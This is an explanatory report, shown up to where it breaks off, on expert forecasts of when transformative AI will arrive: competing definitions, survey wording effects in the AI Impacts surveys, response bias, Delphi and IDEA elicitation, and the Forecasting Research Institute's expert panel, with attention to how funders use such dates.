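# Expert Forecasts of When Transformative AI Will Arrive, and Their Use in Grantmaking

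## What is being forecast, and why does a grantmaker want to know?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody can measure how far off it is, and AI developers give dates decades apart. Governments, companies and charitable foundations still have to plan for it, so they use forecasts, which attach probabilities to dates. Some forecasts are the judgments of informed people, and others are calculated from computing power, spending or the measured performance of AI systems.

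The date matters to a foundation because grants take different lengths of time to produce results. Testing a model that a company is about to release helps within months, while a doctorate, a book or a new research field needs years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two examples. Outreach to school and college students seems much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Backing politicians who run for junior office is also more valuable if it arrives later, because they need time to reach senior office.

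In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers one such choice, whether to write a book. A book takes about five years to go from plan to influence, and Ord gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving within five years. If the book would be useless once AI arrives, its expected value is four fifths of what it would otherwise be. In general, a project worth V that needs T years to mature has an expected value of V × (1 − p), where p is the probability that AI arrives within those T years. For a funder who puts p at 80%, the book's expected value is only a fifth of V, so the book would have to be five times as good as a quick alternative to be equally worth funding.

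The formula is crude. Ord adds that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects whatever the value of p. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people who accept the same forecast can still reasonably make different decisions because their values and constraints differ. But every version of the calculation requires some view of p.

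The best documented funder to have faced this problem is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it first supported AI safety in 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion in total. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), commitments to AI safety, security and building those fields came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. One team there now plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams work by theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. The head of this grantmaking thinks most of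 the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late.

Funders with no AI programme may also need an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, written by an alternative-protein grantmaker, argues that grantmakers outside AI are acting as though AGI were not coming.

### What counts as arrival

Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI twice. The rough definition covers any AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed definition, which a system or technology meets by passing any one of three tests:

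- AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to win wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

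Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. People can judge whether AI meets the rough definition only once the transition is under way, because that definition depends on AI's historical effect. The jobs test concerns only what AI can do, so an observer could in principle apply it before the economy had changed at all.

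Survey researchers use other targets. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about the future of their field. Its main target is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

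Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the second AI Impacts target. It comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the combined forecasts for FAOL and HLMI had medians 69 years apart, although the two sound like the same target.

The abbreviation HLMI can mislead because its definition varies between sources. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, used it with most respondents for "human-level" machine intelligence, meaning machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Karnofsky, drawing on an older survey, used it for AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts wording is the strictest of the three, and a date forecast under one definition does not apply to the others.

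Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has an even less settled meaning, so anyone who asks about it has to define it first. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a demanding definition for the April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Under that definition, given in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. Their answer is therefore a metaprediction, a forecast of what a group of people will later say.

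Three imaginary systems show how far these targets can come apart.

| Imaginary system | Transformative AI, rough | Transformative AI, detailed | HLMI | FAOL | AGI, panel's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scientist that develops the technology behind a new industrial revolution but cannot do most other jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software on general sale that beats top professionals at every desk job, at three times their cost, and has no robots | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
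| Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people but have never left the laboratory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI scientist fails any definition that requires a broad range of abilities. The office software fails HLMI both because it costs more than human workers and because it cannot do physical work such as bricklaying. Whether it passes Karnofsky's jobs test depends on what share of the world's wages goes to desk work, and on whether three times the human cost counts as roughly the same cost. The laboratory machines satisfy HLMI and FAOL because both targets concern only feasibility, but the machines are not on sale and have not yet had any transformative effect.

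Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the least restrictive of these terms. AI could transform the world through a few important fields, such as scientific research or surveillance, while remaining poor at much of what people do. Because a broader definition can be met in more ways, a forecaster should usually expect transformative AI no later than HLMI. The exception is HLMI that exists only in the laboratory, which could come well before transformative AI if AI spreads slowly through the economy.

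None of these thresholds is sharp, and they become harder to pinpoint as AI approaches them. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and plan for it, but on the slope they cannot agree on the step at which they entered it. By early 2026, a piece in *Nature* had argued that existing systems qualified as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

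### Reading a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 writes down the following beliefs, invented here for illustration.

| Date | Probability that transformative AI has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% |
| 2036 | 10% |
| 2043 | 30% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2070 | 70% |
| 2100 | 85% |
| Later than 2100, or never | the remaining 15% |

The whole table is a probability distribution over dates, which people in the field call a timeline. Each row gives the probability of arrival by a certain date, and that date is the quantile for that probability. For example, 2036 is the 10% quantile and 2070 is the 70% quantile. The 50% quantile, 2050, is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

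So "10% by 2036" and "median 2050" are two rows of one forecaster's table, and a newspaper could make that person sound alarmed or relaxed by choosing which to print. The first number also doesn't determine the second. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast for full automation of labor gave 10% within 20 years, by about 2036, but reached 50% only after 122 years, around 2138. In the same year, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which doesn't imply a particular median. Still, he wrote that without that claim, AI would probably have remained one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not so high a priority.

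The row a funder needs depends on when the project matures. For a project that starts in 2026 and matures in ten years, the invented forecaster's p is 10%, and the funder doesn't need the median. For one that matures in 2050, p is 50%.

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose this forecaster gives a median date on the assumption that transformative AI arrives by 2100. Half of 85% is 42.5%, which the forecaster reaches around 2047, so the assumption alone moves the median three years earlier. The panel's 2026 forecast has this form. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between those years. This calculation is rough, because the 80% and the dates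 are separate medians across the panel and may not match any one person's belief, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" would still overstate what the experts said.

People also quote the mode, the single most likely year, which can mislead badly. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks most people who heard "four years" from Kokotajlo would take it to mean between three and five, when the forecast actually meant that such AI might come next year or in a quarter of a century.

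Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time, and so on. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting lacks them.

### Where the estimates come from

Funders have drawn on four sources of estimates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

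Mass surveys put a fixed set of questions to as many researchers as will answer. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, all recently published in leading AI venues. Surveying so many people guards against picking a convenient few. But Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting. Karnofsky's main complaint about the surveys available in 2016 was that people seemed to be answering off the cuff.

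The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of people every month, so it can see when individuals change their minds, which it could not do with a new sample each time. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who earned that name by making very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

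Small groups of advisers offer more depth than surveys, because no survey respondent gives as much time. Before the 2016 decision, Karnofsky talked at length with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which technical problems remained and how hard they seemed. He acknowledged that the three were close friends, junior in the field and not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check the conversations because they were largely unrecorded.

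Quantitative models break the question of when transformative AI will arrive into smaller questions with numerical answers. In *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020), an Open Philanthropy staff report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it might take to train a transformative system, and when better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would put that amount within a leading developer's reach. In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson set the technical details aside and reasoned from how long other ambitious technologies had taken. Anyone can inspect the steps in such models, but the inputs still have to be chosen, and people choose different ones.

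These sources have not produced a single date, even within one funder. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which collects the models and Karnofsky's essay, says that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. A particular grant may therefore reflect the timeline of the person who recommended it.

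## How are AI researchers surveyed, and how much does the wording matter?

Early surveys of AI researchers were small and mostly relied on people attending a particular conference. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2009, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did the same at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in 2011. People at such events probably take the prospect of human-level AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a broader sample by questioning four groups. One was the "TOP100", the hundred most cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine, of whom 29 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human was 2050, compared with 2040 for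 people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) still cites the survey, by way of Bostrom's 2014 book, as giving a median of 2040 to 2050.

Instead of hand-picking a group, AI Impacts writes to recent authors at leading AI venues, whatever their views or fame. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the forecasts from the 2024 round are hard to find. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog had still not published them by January 2026. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but this finding concerns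 policy rather than timing. The 2023 round is still the one to examine for forecast dates, though its answers are now three years old.

### From the address list to the answers

Grace and colleagues began the 2023 round with about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 92% of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and only a random half of their authors, because the team was sharing its address list with another survey.

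The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that strong feelings about AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

Before inviting everyone, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Most recipients also got an announcement beforehand and four reminders. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses, compared with 17% in 2022.

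The questionnaire contained far more questions than anyone would answer in 15 minutes, so the survey software gave each person a random selection. In 2023 the team analysed answers from 1,714 people about HLMI, which concerns every task, and from 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. Random selection also lets researchers measure the effect of wording. Two large, randomly chosen groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so if they answer two versions of a question very differently, the difference must come from the wording.

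Each respondent gave three dates for each milestone, with a probability for each date. The team fitted a curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves to get the combined forecast.

### Every task or every job

The largest wording effect in the survey separates HLMI from FAOL. It has appeared in every round with published results.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
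|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The original 2016 paper implied 2138 for the first FAOL date. Grace and colleagues now give it as 2136.)

The order of the dates is as odd as the gap between them. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job as well. On that reading, FAOL cannot come later than HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 should give FAOL at least an even chance by then. The two groups' forecasts therefore cannot both be right, but no individual respondent has to have been inconsistent, because the groups were random and each gave only one of the dates.

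AI Impacts asked about every task, but Sarma and colleagues describe the gap as a difference between FAOL and AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which was Müller and Bostrom's target. This makes the gap look less strange than it is, because machines might well reach that lower standard decades before they could take over every occupation. There is no such easy explanation with the wording AI Impacts used.

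Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, they write, it is a framing effect, meaning that people's answers depend partly on how a question is put. Respondents may also see less of a connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions suggest. The questions differed in other ways too. The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question did not. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI one, came after a series of others about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which occupation would be among the last to be automated.

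The paper offers these explanations as untested possibilities, but a rough calculation counts against the one about disruption. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037 if the probability rises in a straight line. FAOL had only a 10% chance by 2037. If worries about disruption explained the whole difference, respondents must have thought science had only about a one in three chance of reaching 2037 without a major disruption, which few AI researchers can have believed in 2023.

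The questions about particular jobs are a more likely explanation. Someone who has just tried to name the last occupation that machines will master is already thinking of a hard case when they reach the question about all occupations. AI Impacts could easily test this by asking one random group the FAOL question without the job questions, and another group the HLMI question after them.

The team also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The projection ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, so it is weak evidence that HLMI will arrive when respondents forecast. But it suggests that the HLMI answers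 fit better than the FAOL answers with what researchers say about their own work.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts matters less to a funder for short projects. Their 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart. In 2023, a funder considering a project that would mature in 2033 would have put the chance of AI arriving first somewhat above 10% using the HLMI forecast and somewhat below 10% using the FAOL forecast. For a project maturing in 2047, the chance is 50% under the HLMI forecast and still well below that under the FAOL forecast. A funder who plans around the median alone could use the HLMI date, which falls within most careers, or the FAOL date, which nearly everyone now working in the field will not live to see.

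### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other large effect comes from the form of the answer. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years: in how many years would there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? It gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities: how likely was HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For most milestones the last interval was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

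When respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, their forecasts reached 50% 17 years after the survey, around 2040. When they were asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year, their forecasts reached 50% after 34 years, around 2057. Someone with a settled timeline would give the same forecast in both versions. If their median were 2050, they would answer 2050 when asked for the 50% year, and 50% when asked about 2050. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the wording must have caused the gap. Grace and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, so it is not limited to one sample. They do not explain why asking about fixed years produces later dates.

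The headline date of 2047 therefore depends on the survey's design. The team asked half its respondents for years and half for probabilities, then combined the answers. The date would have been around 2040 if the team had asked everyone for years and around 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities, even with no change in what the researchers believed. Combining the formats is a sensible way to avoid favouring one, but nothing shows that the middle date is more accurate.

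Answers to questions about very small probabilities can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others, who asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less affected, and nobody has shown an effect of that size for dates. Still, the result is a reason to read the exact question before using any figure from such a survey.

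### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years in the next fourteen months, to 2047. Over those fourteen months, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, while the 10% date for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027.

The obvious explanation for the change is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two rounds, though the survey cannot confirm this. It seems unlikely that the change came from surveying different people. The 2023 round added four venues, whose authors might have been more enthusiastic about AI, but 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues used in 2022. Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. The change was also too large to put down to chance. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities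 format, a difference that big would appear in about one in ten thousand surveys if opinion had not changed.

Because the wording stayed the same, this comparison avoids the problem that makes the dates themselves unreliable. If the fixed-years format adds about a decade to everyone's answer, it does so in both years and doesn't change the difference between them. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner than they are for the 2047 date itself. But the size of the change still depends on the question, since one date moved 13 years earlier over the same fourteen months and the other moved 48 years earlier.

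Forecasts for nearer milestones moved less. Respondents in both rounds dated the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average, their dates moved one year earlier, though the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Of the 18 tasks that the team had also asked about in 2016, researchers in the later rounds put 15 further off than the 2016 respondents had. Funders would therefore be wrong to apply the 13-year shift to all of AI.

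Each round surveys a new sample, so the 13-year shift could also reflect small revisions by nearly everyone or large ones by a minority.

### Who answers

After the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarmism. Critics were mainly concerned with the questions about human extinction, to which the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version. But the same worry applies to the forecasts of dates, because if 85% of the people invited do not answer, those who do may be unusual.

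Some parts of Grace's reply are stronger than others. The AI Impacts survey's response rate is respectable. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median of 26%, but rates were lower for big mailing lists, and about 10% would be normal for a list of more than 20,000 people. Other surveys of AI researchers are a more useful comparison. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* did somewhat better, with 524 answers from 2,652 people, or about 20%. A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers got 327 answers from a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. A University College London survey, 1.5 times the size of the AI Impacts one, had a response rate of 4%, according to Grace. The UCL team chose a very different headline for its results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the answer in its title as "our survey suggests not".

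A typical response rate doesn't rule out bias, since every survey with a low rate has the same problem. Grace also points out that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so, contrary to a common misunderstanding, few people can have quit because they disliked the questions about extinction. But about 3,270 people opened the survey, fewer than one in five of those with working addresses, and their behaviour is weak evidence about those who never opened it.

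The best reply to the claim that committed activists produced the 5% median for extinction or something similarly bad is to check the result without them. If people who care a great deal about AI risk were overrepresented in the survey, removing them should change the median. Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was still 5%.

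This answer is less complete for dates. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace reports no such exercise for HLMI, although the team has published the anonymised data and anyone could try it. The vague invitation also helps less here, because it left out risk but did give the subject as the future of AI progress, and people who find that exciting may be more willing to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. The available evidence on dates, however, suggests a bias in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. Correcting for that would move the combined date earlier. Women also responded less often, at about 66% of the average rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot shift the combined result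 by much.

There is no sign of a large bias in the dates, but one hasn't been ruled out. Grace suggests offering some people far more than $50 to respond and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently. This would be expensive, but probably worth the money for a funder who relies on the survey results.

The survey's two funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which is also among the organisations that might use the answers. Grace doubts that this influenced anything, because money for such work has been easy to find and much of it goes straight to the respondents. However, only Grace's word supports the claim that money has been easy to find. The team also published its questions and data and, in 2023, registered its analysis plan in advance. These steps are a better safeguard because they let outsiders check whether the analysis was slanted, though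 a slant in the choice of questions would be harder to detect.

### How much thought is behind an answer

The 2023 results support Karnofsky's complaint about off-the-cuff answers, partly because only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues use this figure to defend the survey, and it does ease the worry that enthusiasts dominated it. But it is a weakness for anyone who wants carefully considered forecasts.

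Some of the answers also look hurried. The team discarded answers from 206 people, about one in thirteen of those who dated any milestone, because they gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. This is impossible because any milestone reached by 2033 has also been reached by 2043. Another 67 people made their probabilities add up to 100%, apparently because they had misread the question. These errors occurred even though the designers had tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students.

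Grace does not claim that the answers are deeply considered. The AI Impacts FAQ defends the survey on the grounds that guessing is unavoidable. A government that chooses between regulating a technology and speeding it up is relying on some view of the future, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run the survey, which can also refute claims that AI researchers are all unconcerned or all think advanced AI is centuries away. But it does little to help a funder decide whether 2047 is a better planning date than 2040 or 2057. Grace seems to agree, and advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates that need more careful analysis, not as numbers to act on directly.

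The remaining objection is that AI experts may be poor forecasters, especially as the arrival of HLMI depends on investment, politics and chip supply as well as research. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They note that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that most must be wrong. But they hope that the average of many poor guesses can still be good.

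That can happen when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel. Pooling does not remove an error that the question itself introduces, since everyone who reads the question is exposed to it. The HLMI forecast pooled answers from 1,714 people, and the two formats still produced forecasts 17 years apart.

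## What do standing panels and structured discussion add?

In a one-off survey, someone who misreads a question never finds out, and the researchers usually don't either. Respondents also don't learn what the others know. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol address both problems by having experts answer, see how others answered, and then answer again. In a standing panel, the same people answer questions for months or years, so researchers can see who has changed their mind.

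### Answering twice

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone. The coordinator sends back an anonymous summary, which usually gives the median, the range covering the middle half of the answers, and the experts' reasons. Experts with unusual answers may have to explain them. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing or the group reaches a limit set in advance. The group's forecast is usually the median of the last round.

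In a meeting, junior researchers may defer to a famous professor, and people who have stated a view aloud are reluctant to drop it. Anonymity reduces both problems. Feedback also lets experts share information. If one expert reports that a chip factory is two years behind schedule, the others can allow for it in the next round. But the coordinator cannot easily tell why answers converge. Some experts change their forecasts because they have read a good argument. Others do so because they are far from the median and assume they must be wrong, which makes the group look more certain without improving its forecast.

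The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and others developed in Australia, keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk in between. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it.
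2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts compare evidence and check that they have understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private, so nobody loses face by changing their mind or feels pressed to follow the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The coordinator combines the second answers by a formula, often a plain average, which spares the group from bargaining over a consensus. Some versions give more weight to people who did well on test questions.

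Suppose four experts give 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100 as their median dates for AI that can do all desk work. The average is 2060. During discussion, they discover that the expert who gave 2100 was also thinking of plumbing and surgery. That expert changes the answer to 2060 and the others keep theirs. The average falls by ten years, to 2050, because all four are now answering the same question, even though none has learned anything new about AI. If different readings of the question explain the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, a discussion like this might reveal them in an afternoon. AI Impacts could not discover them from the dates alone, however many people it surveyed.

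Discussion takes hours of each expert's time, which limits the size of the group. Confident speakers can still sway the others before they make their second estimates.

Full Delphi or IDEA exercises on when AGI will arrive are hard to find. A 2022 tournament on existential risk had some of the same features. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and argument, with incentives for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Q16 PBC (2026), a public benefit corporation, recruited volunteers for a quarterly panel that uses structured elicitation to assess how capable AI is, rather than when transformative AI will arrive. Panelists give a few hours a quarter and cannot work for any of the companies they assess. The first full cycle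 is planned for October 2026.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years. Members answer about once a month, alone and without a discussion step. They can compare their forecasts with the group's once the institute publishes the results, which gives them a slow, weak version of Delphi's feedback.

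Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited from four professions, whereas AI Impacts invited only people who had published at AI venues.

| Group | Main ways the institute found them | Experts at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Heavily cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
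| AI industry | Contributors to leading models, and staff of well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Leading economists, including those who study AI and technology | 68 |
| Policy | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 119 |

These 339 people completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) took part. The institute also accepted recommendations from the people it invited, which is presumably how most of the other 59 joined.

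The people who joined differed from the full group invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. (The institute defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.) Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that both groups counted roughly in proportion to their share of the invitations, and the main results hardly changed. This is a better check than the AI Impacts survey offers for its dates, though weighting can correct only for traits the researchers measured. Open Philanthropy helped fund this panel too.

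Panelists also spend more time on each answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or about eight minutes a question, since a survey has five or six forecasting questions. AI Impacts designed its whole questionnaire to take about 15 minutes. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. But panels lose members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

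For most quantities, panelists give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For example, the institute asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median answers for the three quantiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. The range gives some indication of how unsure people are, which a single best guess would not.

The accuracy prizes use a scoring rule that rewards honest quantiles. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point an answer is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. Raising an answer by one point therefore increases the penalty by 0.75 if the outcome falls below the answer and reduces it by 0.25 if the outcome falls above. These effects balance when the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below the answer, which is the definition of a 25% quantile, so panelists minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.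 The incentive weakens if large prizes go only to the top scorers, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because an extreme forecast then gives a better chance of coming first. Prizes also do little for forecasts of dates decades away, because no prize paid in the next few years can depend on those outcomes.

Panelists also write down their reasons, which can change how a forecast should be read. In a wave published in February 2026, they forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, and the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group in its short summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many who gave early dates had also written that the milestone would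 mean little, because AI systems get many attempts and many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in defending their reputation, but it took these caveats from the institute's full report.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions as the experts. The superforecasters' answers help test the objection that AI experts may know the field but forecast badly. At the launch, the superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall than the experts, and the public expected less than the experts on most questions. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. For example, they expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two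 years earlier than the experts did. So the experts' dates don't seem to be the result of poor forecasting skill. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much nearer deadlines, and agreement between the groups doesn't show that either is right about 2050.

### When a share of votes became a probability

The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a "23% chance" of matching reality most closely, and the slow one a 28% chance.

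The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. This is a metaprediction, and its answer is a share of votes rather than a probability. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares it to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote may think his chance of winning is 80% or 90%.

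Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects the evidence to be so clear that the whole panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", the panelist could answer 30%, the average of 100% and 0% weighted by their chances, or 0%, the more likely outcome. Bouchard makes the same point with an Icelandic volcano. If people are asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say it has erupted, the sensible answers are close to 0% or 100%, whatever probability they give to an eruption.

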